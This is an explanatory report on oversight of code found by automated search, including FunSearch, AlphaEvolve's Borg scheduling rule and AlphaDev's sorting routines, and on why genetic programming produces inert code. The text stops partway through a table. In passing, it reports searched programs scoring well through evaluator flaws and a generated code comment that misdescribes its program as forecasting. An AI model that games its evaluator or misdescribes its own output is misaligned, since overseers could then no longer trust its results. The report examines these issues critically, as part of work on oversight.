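# Oversight of machine-discovered code in critical infrastructure

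## How search produces code and what overseeing it means

Machine-discovered code is code that an automated search found by proposing many programs and keeping those that scored well. People choose the task and the scoring method. The resulting code is often small, such as a rule that picks a machine for the next job in a data centre, a policy for what a cache keeps, a sorting routine, or a kernel (a small routine for one heavy computation, usually on a graphics processor or similar chip). These programs run so often that even a one percent gain can justify a long search.

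Overseeing this code means that the people responsible for a system can judge, with good reason, whether to run the code, notice when it goes wrong, and change or remove it.

### The search loop

Bin packing is a convenient example. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next appears, using as few bins as possible overall. Scheduling jobs on a cluster is a similar problem, with machines as bins and jobs as items. Since nobody knows what will arrive next, practitioners use a heuristic, a rule that quickly gives good decisions but doesn't guarantee the best ones. A common heuristic, "best fit", puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

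A search needs a starting program and an evaluator, meaning the tests, simulator or timer that scores each candidate. Suppose the candidates are rules for packing items into bins that hold 10 units each. The evaluator runs each rule on a single list of eight items, whose sizes in order of arrival are 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 4, 5 and 6, and counts the bins used. The sizes add up to 40, so no rule can use fewer than 4 bins.

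| Round | Rule for the next item | Bins used |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Try only the newest bin; if the item does not fit, open another | 6 |
| 1 | Use the fullest bin that has room (best fit) | 5 |
| 2 | Use an occupied bin only if at least 3 units would stay free | 7 |
| 3 | Use the fullest bin where the item would leave either nothing or at least 3 units free; otherwise open another | 4 |

In each round, the search proposes a change to a program, runs the changed program in the evaluator, and selects which programs the next proposal will build on. Round 1 produces a program that is better than the starting one. The program from round 2 is worse than the starting one, but many searches keep some weaker programs in a pool because an idea that fails alone may work in combination. Round 3 combines the programs from rounds 1 and 2.

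The final rule wins because no item on the list is smaller than 3, so a gap of 1 or 2 can never be filled, and best fit leaves two such gaps. The search had no explicit instruction that small items were absent, but the evaluator scored rules on a list without them, which favored rules that avoid small gaps. If the stream had stopped after the first two items, the winning rule would have used two bins where best fit uses one.

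*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that runs this loop with a large language model (LLM) writing the proposals. For bin packing, the search started from the best-fit heuristic. Each prompt shows the model two earlier programs in order of score, then the header of a third, and the model writes the third program's body. The evaluator discards programs that run too long, use too much memory or return invalid output. The rest go into a database divided into separate populations. Every four hours, the system clears the worse half of the populations and restarts each with the best program from one of the remaining populations. A result took on the order of a million samples from the LLM.

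Later systems need far fewer model queries. In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) used 2,000 queries over 20 generations to search for a bin-packing rule. They scored each candidate by dividing a lower bound on the number of bins needed by the number it used, and the best score rose from 0.962 to 0.993. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The new system can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. An engineer marks the blocks that the system may change, and the model returns edits to them.

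### Three families of search

Genetic programming evolves programs through mutation, recombination and selection. A person must first write the mutation and recombination operations, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe as difficult work that requires knowledge of each problem. These operations typically change code at random, without using the patterns common in code written by programmers.

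A superoptimiser starts from code that already works and looks for faster machine code with the same effect. The idea dates from the 1980s, and before LLMs researchers tried it with systematic enumeration, genetic search, random sampling and reinforcement learning. The original program defines the correct output for every input, so a candidate that produces a different output is wrong. A rule for packing items into bins has no such reference, so one can only compare it with other rules by how many bins it uses.

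In LLM-driven search, a language model writes the changes. This can count as genetic programming with an unusual mutation operator, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out, but the model has learned from human code and its output resembles that code, down to variable names and comments. The families of search methods overlap in practice. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a superoptimisation agent, and in one of their tasks it sped up compiler-generated code for attention, the core computation of most language models, with the unmodified code as reference. Decades of experiments on genetic programming are therefore relevant to LLM-driven search where they concern selection, which both methods use, but they are much less informative about the text a language model writes.

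### What counts as critical infrastructure

The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines critical infrastructure as an asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or a part of one, "which is necessary for the provision of an essential service". Essential services are those crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The American definition dates from 2001 and covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. It is still law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes.

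Power, transport and drinking water are familiar kinds of critical infrastructure. The European directive's annex also lists cloud computing providers, data centre providers and trust service providers, which issue and vouch for digital signatures and certificates. In 2024 the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, giving them the same status as water, energy and emergency services, because patient records and financial systems now depend on them.

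These definitions do not single out schedulers, databases or cryptographic libraries, but they include such software as part of larger systems. A hospital's records sit in a database, the database runs on machines that a scheduler assigns, and the connections between them rely on a cryptographic library. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift in American policy from protecting listed assets towards keeping functions going across interdependent systems, an approach that naturally includes the software those functions depend on. The same approach limits concern to faults that could interrupt a function, such as a scheduling rule that leaves jobs stranded and stops a service. A rule that wastes one percent of a fleet is only an expense.

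Machine-discovered code may also spread from data centres to older utilities. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026, and *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) suggests load balancing on smart grids as one use.

### Four questions that run together

Overseeing machine-discovered code involves four separate questions: whether the code passes its tests, whether it is correct on all inputs, whether a person understands it, and whether reliance on it is justified. It is easy to mistake a yes to any one of these for a yes to the others.

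Tests check code on only some inputs. Showing that it is correct on all inputs requires a specification, which states what the code must do, and an argument that covers every case. With the attention code, AlphaEvolve compared each modified version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Understanding code means being able to predict what it will do, explain why it works and change it safely. Whether to rely on code for a particular use depends partly on how much damage a failure would do and whether the working conditions resemble the tested ones.

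FunSearch found a bin-packing rule called c14 that had excellent test results. The item sizes in the tests came from a Weibull distribution, a family of curves that resembles many real scheduling loads. On streams of 5,000 items, c14 used 0.68% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, while best fit used 3.98% more. At 100,000 items, the figures were 0.03% and 3.79%.

Whether the bin-packing rule is correct depends on what the specification requires. The rule only ranks bins that can hold the item, so it cannot overfill a bin, whatever items arrive. There is no similar guarantee on how many bins it will use.

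As for understanding, Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tried to work out what c14 does. The code is only a few lines long. For an item of size *s*, a bin with free space *b* and a full capacity *c*, it computes

(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³

and flips the sign for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. It then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. At that subtraction, they report, reading the code stopped helping. They ran the rule against "worst fit", which picks the emptiest bin, and compared the two item by item. Roughly, c14 takes an exact fit if there is one; failing that, it uses the emptiest bin, provided that more than about 20 units would stay free; otherwise it opens a new bin. That threshold appears nowhere in the code. Even this summary departs noticeably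 from what the rule really does.

Whether anyone should rely on c14 depends on the workload. When Liu and colleagues raised the bin capacity from 100 to 500 and cut the stream to 1,000 items, the FunSearch rule used 6.75% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 4.50% for best fit. Herrmann and Pallez also found that c14 did badly on other item distributions. They cite *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a benchmark of five LLM-generated packing rules on large and varied datasets, as evidence that many such rules do poorly outside narrow clusters of cases.

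A related rule, c12, is much easier to follow. It is a series of if-statements, ten lines of which can be deleted because they never affect a decision. (In genetic programming, such lines are called introns.) The remaining lines amount to filling a bin almost completely or leaving plenty of room in it. Herrmann and Pallez turned that idea into a simple rule with two adjustable thresholds. With the thresholds tuned to each distribution, their rule used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 0.12% fewer than c14. All their experiments, including the tuning, could finish within minutes on a laptop. They concede that it probably helped to know beforehand that best fit could be beaten.

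Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable". They were comparing the programs with a bare list of numbers, and even c14 does well in that comparison. Their claim also has support from a combinatorics problem, where they noticed a symmetry in a program that FunSearch had found, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got a better result. Herrmann and Pallez set a stricter standard: a reader should be able to predict what the method will do. Their standard is better for oversight because an operator has to foresee how a rule will behave when the workload changes.

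### The missing author

When a person has written the code, an odd line usually has a reason, which a reviewer can ask for or look for in the change history. Nobody can say why c14 subtracts the neighbouring bin's score, beyond the fact that a program containing that line scored well.

Somebody had a purpose for most human-written code, and a colleague can often reconstruct it, whereas code found by search may never have had one. The difference is not absolute, because plenty of human code has outlived its authors, and programmers also try constants until something works.

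Language models supply explanations when prompted for them, but some searches don't include them. A bin-packing prompt printed in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer* (2026) shows the model two earlier rules with their average bin counts, 45.3 and 42.1, and requests a better one as code "without explanation". Liu and colleagues have the model describe each idea in words before coding it, which improved the results considerably. Over three runs, the average excess over the lower bound was 0.66% with descriptions and 2.57% with code alone. But the model writes the description before the program is scored, so it cannot explain why the program won. The description of their best rule names the terms of the formula, including a utilisation ratio, a "dynamic adjustment" and an exponentially decaying factor, but doesn't say why they should save bins.

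Other generated text is misleading. A note in the top-scoring packing program in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) describes the program as performing "real-time adaptive learning and forecasting". The inputs listed in the note include the item's size, the bins' capacities and a string of numerical weights. A forecast would need some record of past items, which the weights do not provide. Published examples can also make generated code look better explained than it was. Romera-Paredes and colleagues added the comments by hand to the short rule they chose to print.

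Selection shapes the code in place of an author's purpose, and it rewards whatever the evaluator measures. Designers can include readability in the measure. FunSearch favours shorter programs when it picks examples for the next prompt, and AlphaEvolve lets users add a grade for simplicity. Without some such pressure, programs can accumulate lines that do nothing, or score well through a flaw in the evaluator. A search can also go wrong with an evaluator that scores accurately. Liu and colleagues ran a stripped-down version of their system that evolved code without descriptions and scored candidates only on streams of 5,000 items. On streams of that length, its best rule used 3.23% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 4.08% for best fit. On streams of 1,000 items from the same distribution, the same rule used 148.63% more bins than the bound.

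## Reports from systems where searched code is in use

Since at least May 2024, Google's data centres have run a scheduling rule much like the packing rules above. Novikov and colleagues described the rule in their 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve, along with a kernel and a chip circuit. A year later, they reported further uses in a database and in caches.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

| What the search changed | How it scored candidates | Later checks | Stated gain |
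|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule for Borg, which assigns jobs to machines | Simulator fed with past workloads and capacity | Recent workloads the search had not seen; measurements after rollout | 0.7% of worldwide computing resources recovered |
| Tiling rule for a matrix kernel used to train Gemini models | Running time on real chips, for half of the input shapes collected from users | The other half of the shapes | Kernel 23% faster on average; training time down 1% |
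| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Area and power use | Verification of its function; review by chip designers | Unneeded bits removed; no figure |
| Compaction rule in the Spanner database | Not stated | Not stated | 20% less write amplification |
| Cache replacement policies | Not stated | Not stated | Two days' work in place of months; no performance figure |

Tiling means cutting a large multiplication into blocks that suit the chip's memory. The choice of blocks affects how long the kernel takes but not the mathematics. Spanner writes new data in batches and later merges them in a process called compaction, and every merge rewrites some of the data. Write amplification is the ratio of the amount of data written to storage to the amount the user asked to write.

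Google limited the damage a bad rule could do in the scheduler and the kernel. Borg first finds the machines that are available and able to run a job, and the searched rule only ranks those. A poor ranking could still leave jobs waiting while processors or memory stand idle, but it can't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

The 0.7% figure has better support than the others because it held on unseen workloads and again after the rollout. However, Novikov and colleagues give no range for it and don't explain how they separated the rule's effect from other changes in the fleet. Their estimates of the labour saved are less precise. They put tuning the kernel by hand at several months in the white paper, but at weeks in the announcement published the same week.

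The circuit change may not have improved the finished chip. AlphaEvolve removed some bits from the circuit's description, and the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the white paper acknowledges that the synthesis tools used to turn such descriptions into hardware made the same saving independently, which the announcement does not mention.

There is less evidence from systems outside Google. The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to find routes 10.4% more efficient than its earlier ones, which saves over 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. For electricity grids, Novikov and colleagues report that an improved neural network finds workable settings for the flow of power in over 88% of problems, up from 14%. This result describes the model's performance, and a grid operator would still need another method for the remaining cases. Google's list of outside users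 includes no power company or telecoms operator.

These reports don't give a success rate. The developers list what went into service and worked, but they don't report how many searches produced nothing that engineers would accept, or how many rules Google deployed and later withdrew.

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for a rule for LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project. The rule decides when to "inline" a function, which means copying its body into the place that calls it. Other code first checks whether inlining is allowed, so any rule that fits into the compiler yields correct programs. The search scored each rule by the compiled size of a Google search application. After a day and a half, the best rule made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. On more than ten production programs, the average saving was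 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the neural network then in use. The 8.79% saving is probably the "nearly 9%" reduction in software size that Google announced in May 2026.

A second search, for speed, started from a rule that never inlines anything and stalled after 60 rounds at 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule. A newer language model, starting from the same rule, still hadn't beaten LLVM's rule after 100 rounds, or about a week. It made more progress only when it started from the best rule of the first attempt.

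The size rule has 143 lines of working code, compared with 2,115 in the human-written version. Chen and colleagues could explain much of it. For instance, it readily inlines a function with only one caller, because the separate copy then disappears. They warn against assuming that short code is maintainable. Their rule optimizes only for size, and they don't know whether a rule with the scope of LLVM's default would be as short.

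### Working through the Borg rule

The Borg rule is shorter still, and Novikov and colleagues print it in full. For each machine it computes two fractions: *c*, the share of the machine's free processor capacity (CPU) that the job would take, and *m*, the share of its free memory. The score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg picks the machine with the highest score, subject to other objectives.

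Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has the same free memory but 20 free cores, so *c* is 0.1 and the score is −(0.1 + 0.5 + 5 + 0.2) = −5.8. The rule chooses A, although B has more free cores. The job would use half of B's free memory but leave 18 cores free, and many of those might then sit idle for lack of memory.

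The table adds two more machines and a second job, which needs the same memory but almost no CPU.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | Score for 2 cores, 8 GB | Score for 0.01 cores, 8 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | −3.0 | −200.5 |
| B | 20 | 16 GB | −5.8 | −1,000.5 |
| C | 8 | 32 GB | −2.5 | −200.3 |
| D | 1 | 16 GB | cannot run it | −50.5 |

The last two terms of the formula measure balance. They are smallest when the job takes equal shares of the free CPU and memory, so the rule favours machines whose free CPU and memory are in the same ratio as the job's needs. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, which is why C beats A. Balance usually matters more, because *c* + *m* can't exceed 2 for a job that fits, while the penalty for imbalance has no limit.

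The names in the code obscure the rule's preference for machines with more room. The two fractions are named "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", and a residual is normally what is left over. A reader who trusted the names would conclude that the rule favors machines with little left over, as best fit does. Simple arithmetic shows that, among equally balanced machines, it does the opposite. It is harder to see why choosing the roomier machine should strand fewer resources, and Novikov and colleagues say only that the rule is tailored to Google's workloads and capacity.

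When a job requests almost no CPU, *m*/*c* becomes very large and outweighs the other terms. The rule then selects the machine with the least free CPU per unit of free memory, which is D. This is sensible, since D has memory that few other jobs could use. But the total amount of free CPU and memory now has almost no effect on the score. C has twice as much of both as A, and their scores differ by about 0.1%. If Borg adds this score to others, a value of −1,000 could also outweigh them.

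A request for exactly zero CPU would make the printed function divide by zero, and the function has no check to prevent this. In Python, which the printed code resembles, the program would stop with an error. In many other languages, every machine would score minus infinity, so the function could not rank them. A minimum request enforced elsewhere in Borg would prevent the problem, and an engineer reviewing the rule would need to know whether one exists.

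### Readable code and a counterintuitive circuit

Google could have used deep reinforcement learning for Borg, with a trained neural network doing the ranking. Novikov and colleagues write that code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities they call essential in a mission-critical system. The worked example mostly supports them. In a few minutes with a calculator, a reader can find the rule's main preferences and one input worth questioning, which is much more than anyone could learn by reading a network's weights.

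In the May 2026 report, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. The report doesn't identify the circuit. If it is the one from 2025, Dean's description is much more impressive than the white paper's, which called it a "simple code rewrite". Ordinary tools also found that rewrite.

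If the counterintuitive design is a new circuit, the two kinds of praise can still be reconciled. An arithmetic circuit has an exact specification, so engineers can confirm that a strange design gives the right answers without understanding why it is efficient. Amazon similarly uses formal proofs to verify cryptographic code rearranged by the superoptimiser SLOTHY. A scheduling rule has no such specification, so people need to be able to predict what it will do. This argument depends on the circuit having passed a thorough check, but Google described checks for the 2025 circuit and none for the counterintuitive one. A mistake in a circuit would also be harder to undo, since Google can replace a scheduling rule across its fleet but can't replace a circuit in chips it has already made.

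### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Much more is public about one earlier case. In January 2022 DeepMind submitted three sorting routines to libc++, LLVM's version of the C++ standard library. The routines were found by AlphaDev, a reinforcement learning system, and sort three, four or five items. Larger sorts call them repeatedly. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) estimate that the routines run trillions of times a day.

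AlphaDev built each routine from scratch in assembly, a processor's basic instructions. It added one instruction at a time, ran the partial program on test lists, and received a reward for correct output and for short or fast code. For lists of three items, the tests covered every possible ordering.

One of AlphaDev's discoveries is the "swap move". A usual way to sort three items *A*, *B* and *C* is to put *B* and *C* in order first, then find the smallest of all three in later steps. AlphaDev's version finds only the smaller of *A* and *B*, which is enough because *B* is already no larger than *C*. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, say this "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut".

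Without that earlier step, the shortcut can sort incorrectly. Justine (2023), a programmer who thought DeepMind had explained the discovery poorly, translated the published instructions into runnable assembly. The translated code turns 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3 but turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3. The translation reverses the direction of the comparisons, so it works only when the second item is at least as large as the third, and nothing in the instructions indicates this condition.

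DeepMind's engineers worked out what the routines did and rewrote them in C++, where they could state the condition. A comment above the relevant helper function in LLVM's source file says that two of its three inputs must already be in order. Unlike the subtraction in c14, the odd step in AlphaDev's code had a reason that people could find and record. Processors don't run AlphaDev's exact instructions, because a compiler translates the C++ back into assembly. For five items, DeepMind chose a 43-instruction routine that led to faster C++ over one with 42 instructions.

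Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. Search accounts for only part of this gain. The old library code had many branches, points where the processor must predict the result of a comparison and loses time when the prediction is wrong. Sorting networks, a human invention, avoid branches by making a fixed series of comparisons. AlphaDev saved one instruction out of 18 over the best of these networks for three items, none out of 28 for four, and four out of 46 for five. The four-item routine in the library is an ordinary sorting network. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gains to both the branch-free code and the swap move, but don't say how much each contributed.

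### What the reviewers asked for

Gelmi (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, told LLVM's reviewers from the start that the functions came from reinforcement learning. The public review lasted ten weeks, and Gelmi wrote in it as marcogelmi.

The first reply came after 22 minutes and asked for a better name for a helper function called "magic swap". Louis Dionne, who had the final say, later objected that the label "internal" on the new routines was uninformative, and the label was changed to "maybe branchless". One reviewer checked the sorting logic and was satisfied.

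Most of the discussion was about when to use the code, which avoids branches but makes more comparisons on average. That trade-off is worthwhile for plain numbers, but programmers can supply their own comparison, and a slow one would cancel the gain. Gelmi tried the routines on a slightly more complicated data type and found them up to 14% slower on an Arm processor. Dionne suggested using them only with simple comparisons, such as the built-in "less than". After Gelmi made that change, Dionne called the patch "a no-brainer" and approved it in April 2022.

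The reviewers also asked for more tests. The existing tests checked that the output was in order, but not that it contained the same items as the input, so a routine that returned 1, 1, 1 for every list would have passed. Gelmi's new tests check both.

The keyword "inline" stayed in the code without a good explanation. It should have made no difference there, and Dionne wanted to delete it, but Gelmi found that deleting it slowed some of the benchmarks. Dionne suspected a compiler bug and agreed to keep the keyword if it helped, which is the same reason a search would have kept it.

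Reviewers could have asked most of these questions of anyone who offered a faster sort. The routines had no human author to question, but Gelmi's team gave useful answers because it understood them well enough to say when they would help or hurt.

### How the code fared later

*Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) tidied the library but kept AlphaDev's routines. It removed "maybe branchless" from their names, and each routine now shares a name with its older, branching counterpart. The compiler chooses between them according to the data and the comparison.

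The rest of the episode shows that code can cause problems even when people wrote it and could read it. Dionne (2024) approved the patch as a cleanup with no meaningful change in function, but asked for an explanation because this wasn't obvious. Three weeks after the patch was merged, Di Bella (2024) reported that collections of about 300 items or fewer took around 20% longer to sort. Kornienko (2024) put the slowdown at 5% to 25% depending on the platform. Collections of more than 5,000 items sorted 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but Kornienko's production code used smaller ones. Another user, eaeltsin (2024), asked for a quick decision because the uncertainty was blocking internal releases. LLVM withdrew the patch that day, 20 September.

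Kutenin (2024), a Google engineer who had helped to write a new version of the sort function, then found an older fault. The library's test for simple comparisons, added with AlphaDev's patch, recognised a comparison only in a particular form. Since 1 February 2023, another part of the sort had been passing comparisons in a different form, so the test failed and a fast method that engineers had written for dividing up large lists stayed switched off for almost 19 months. The lists were still sorted correctly, so a test of correctness would not have caught the fault. Klauser's patch had accidentally switched the method back on, with mixed results for speed. LLVM restored the patch on 30 October on the grounds that it did more good than harm.

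Kutenin's diagnosis concerns that method, not AlphaDev's routines. It shows how a condition on the use of fast code can stop working without anyone noticing when somebody edits the code around it. The condition Dionne proposed was sound, but experienced maintainers lost track of whether it worked.

AlphaDev also found a hash function, which turns data into a number so that a program can look it up quickly. Mankowitz and Michi report that it was 30% faster on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and that it went into Abseil, an open-source C++ library. Hash functions are harder to check than sorting routines because many different outputs are acceptable if they spread the data evenly. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a commenter who seems to have worked on the project recalled that the function "almost passed" SMHasher, a standard test suite. The commenter said that it had spread the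 data well on real workloads, so the team tried it in production and kept it there. Another commenter objected that such suites are never complete and would have preferred a function with a provable guarantee. If the first account, which is anonymous, is accurate, searched code went into very wide use after failing part of a test suite.

### Production incidents

None of these reports or discussions traces an outage to searched code. The blocked releases of 2024 came from a human-written patch, and the delay was precautionary.

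A more serious fault in the sort function also came from its human developers. They assumed that the user's comparison would be consistent, never placing A before B and also B before A, so their faster version skipped some checks. If the comparison was inconsistent, the code could read memory outside the list. LLVM withdrew the change from release 16 and added optional checks in March 2023. According to the commit message, an estimated 99.9% of users leave such checks off.

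The lack of a known outage is weak evidence that searched code is safe. The fault that Kutenin found was in a public library that anyone could read and time, yet nobody explained it for almost 21 months. If a searched rule wasted capacity or delayed jobs inside one company, outsiders would probably hear of it only if the company told them.

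## Why searched programs grow code that does nothing

The Borg rule fits on one line, but many searched programs contain code that does nothing, like the ten deletable lines in the packing rule c12. A reviewer has to read that code to find out that it doesn't matter. Worse, code that did nothing in the tests may do something on other inputs. Genetic programming researchers have known about the problem since the field began, but they still disagree about its cause.

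### Two kinds of intron

Bloat is growth in program size over the course of a search without a matching gain in score, so a long program isn't necessarily bloated. An intron is a part of a program that can be removed without changing the program's score or output. Some introns are inert on every possible input, and others only on the test inputs.

Suppose a search for a packing rule returns this formula, which scores a bin with free space *b* for an item of size *s*:

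−*b* + 0 × (*b* + *s*) + *b* × max(0, 3 − *s*)

The item goes into the bin with the highest score among those with room. The middle term is always zero, so deleting it never changes a decision. The last term is zero whenever the item has size 3 or more. The eight-item list used earlier to show the search loop had no smaller items, so the last term never affects a decision on that list. Without the two terms, the formula is −*b*, which is best fit.

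If an item of size 1 arrives, the last term becomes 2*b* and the whole formula comes to *b*, so the rule picks the emptiest bin, the opposite of best fit. For an item of size 2, every bin scores zero and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. An engineer who dismissed the last term as dead code because it did nothing in testing would have missed this behaviour. Deleting the term might improve the rule or harm it, and the test list gives no evidence either way.

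*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) uses "intron" more narrowly, for code that has no effect even if someone rewrites it. The expression *b* + *s* qualifies because it is multiplied by zero, so the result is zero whatever replaces it. The paper calls code a "constant" if it returns the same value in every test. On the eight-item list, max(0, 3 − *s*) is a constant, but rewriting it is risky. Changing the 3 to a 6 would make it active for five of the eight items, and changing it to a 7 would make it active for six.

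### Five explanations

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs at the tips. Crossover, the standard form of recombination, replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch from another. Most explanations of bloat start from this operation.

| Explanation | Why programs grow | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Random cuts in a program full of introns usually miss the useful code, so its children keep their scores | Growth consists mainly of introns and slows when crossover does little damage |
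| Hitchhiking | Selection copies useful code, and inert code attached to it is copied too | No growth when selection ignores the score |
| Removal bias | Inert branches tend to be small, but their replacements can be any size | Undamaged children are larger than their parents on average |
| More long programs | Any behaviour has many more long versions than short ones | Growth under any way of changing programs, once improvements become rare |
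| Crossover bias | Repeated crossover creates many tiny programs, which score badly and die out | Growth even without introns |

A random cut has a 10% chance of hitting a useful node in a program with 10 useful nodes out of 100, and a 1% chance in a program with 10 out of 1,000. The two programs have the same score, but more of the larger one's children will work.

Removal bias arises because introns, the code that does nothing, tend to lie near the tips of the tree, where branches are small. Crossover can therefore remove only a small branch without doing harm, but it may insert a large one. Crossover bias does not depend on inert code. Any branch that one program loses, another gains, so crossover alone leaves the average size unchanged but spreads the sizes out. Selection then eliminates programs too small to solve the problem, which raises the average.

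Naik and Dabhi (2013), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming*, trace the hitchhiking explanation to the observation that programs don't grow under random selection and random crossover. This suggests that selection plays a role in growth, but it does little to show which explanation is right, because the other explanations also rely on selection to keep the programs that work. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, found no consensus among practitioners. Several of the mechanisms could operate at once.

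### Very long runs, and runs without crossover

Langdon evolved populations of 500 programs far beyond the point where most researchers stop, changing them only through crossover. The programs had to reproduce a logic circuit with six inputs, in which two inputs select one of the other four to output. The evaluator tried all 64 possible inputs, so code that was inert in the tests was inert everywhere. Code in a scheduling rule that is inert in a simulator might still have an effect elsewhere.

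In a typical run, every program had a perfect score by generation 312, but they kept growing. One program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected the output. By generation 4,000, the programs with perfect scores ranged in size from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but all their effective code was within the same 721 positions around the root of the tree.

The inert code protected the useful code. Over 500 generations, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only beneath a constant, and about one in 260 of those lost its perfect score. Among the few children with changes elsewhere, roughly two in five did. Introns in Langdon's narrow sense accounted for only part of this protection. Most of the rest came from constants, which kept returning the same value even after crossover changed the code beneath them.

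Langdon also examined 6,695 damaged children whose parents both had perfect scores. About half were smaller than the parent that had supplied the root of the tree, and 30% were larger. This fits removal bias, but a much stronger pattern was that 90% of those parents were smaller than average. Small programs had less inert code, so cuts hit working code more often and more of their children failed. Selection then removed those children, which were also small, and the average size rose.

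This evidence favours protection over crossover bias. In the crossover bias explanation, small programs die out because they can't solve the problem, but these small parents had solved it. The distribution of sizes also differed significantly from the one theory predicts for crossover alone.

When every program in a generation had a perfect score, selection had nothing to act on, and the average size fell as well as rose. The sheer number of long programs did not produce steady growth. But some of the declines lasted too long to be random, and Langdon could not explain them. In ten further runs with populations of 50, lasting up to 100,000 generations, the largest programs reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. By the end of each run, the average program size was at most 6% of that run's maximum. Langdon suggests that growth stalls when programs become so large that crossover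 rarely hits the useful code. This would happen at a size of very roughly the population multiplied by the amount of useful code. For the small populations, that estimate was about 25,000 nodes, and the median observed size was 42,507.

In *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, Ratle and Sebag removed crossover. Their search keeps a table of weights for the rules that generate formulas. In each generation it writes new formulas from scratch, then raises the weights of rules used in the best formulas and lowers the weights of rules used in the worst. The task was to rediscover the law for how a spring and a damper in parallel respond to a constant force. Averaged over 20 runs, formula size stayed almost constant, while in standard genetic programming it eventually rose exponentially.

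The result suggests that crossover and inheritance are causes, but it doesn't show which mechanism matters, because a search that copies no programs excludes protection, hitchhiking, removal bias and crossover bias all at once. The search also limited the depth of its formulas, which restrained growth from the abundance of long programs. In the standard runs, the best formula ended up very small even though most formulas in the population were very large, so bloat in a population doesn't always reach the program that engineers receive.

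Deleting introns during the search can make it less effective. Ratle and Sebag cite earlier experiments in which pruning them in every generation made the search perform significantly worse. Dabhi and Chaudhary report that simplifying programs during a run can lead to premature convergence, where the population settles on similar programs before it has found a good one. This may be because pruning removes the protection that introns provide, so every random cut hits useful code.

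Ratle and Sebag used their own search, which has no crossover, to test whether introns are useful for anything besides protecting programs from crossover. They reasoned that if introns were, the search would either grow them or do badly. It did neither, and the better of its two versions found the exact law in 5 of 20 runs. Introns seem to help mainly by protecting programs from crossover, and a finished program no longer needs that protection. This is a good reason to simplify programs after the search instead of during it.

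### The arithmetic of size

Whatever the mechanism, selection can increase average program size only if larger programs tend to score better. This can happen without any program improving, as in Langdon's runs, where most low-scoring programs were small and damaged.

The exact relation is simple for fitness-proportional selection, where a program's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the total of all scores. Write *L* for a program's size and *f* for its score, with higher scores better. The expected size of a parent is the mean of *L* × *f* divided by the mean of *f*. Subtracting the current mean size gives

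expected change in mean size = [mean(*Lf*) − mean(*L*) × mean(*f*)] / mean(*f*) = Cov(*L*, *f*) / mean(*f*)

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when larger programs tend to have higher scores. Crossover doesn't change the average size, so the same formula holds for the children. Poli and McPhee (2008) showed in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* that the formula is a case of Price's theorem, a general result about how selection changes the average of a trait.

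A search can counteract growth by subtracting a penalty *c* × *L* from each score. The covariance between size and the new score is

Cov(*L*, *f* − *cL*) = Cov(*L*, *f*) − *c* × Var(*L*)

where Var is the variance of the sizes. The expected growth is zero when this equals zero, which gives

*c* = Cov(*L*, *f*) / Var(*L*)

Take a population of four programs:

| Program | Size | Score | Chance of selection | Score after penalty | New chance |
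|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 14% | 2.4 | 20% |
| B | 20 | 8 | 29% | 4.8 | 40% |
| C | 30 | 6 | 21% | 1.2 | 10% |
| D | 40 | 10 | 36% | 3.6 | 30% |

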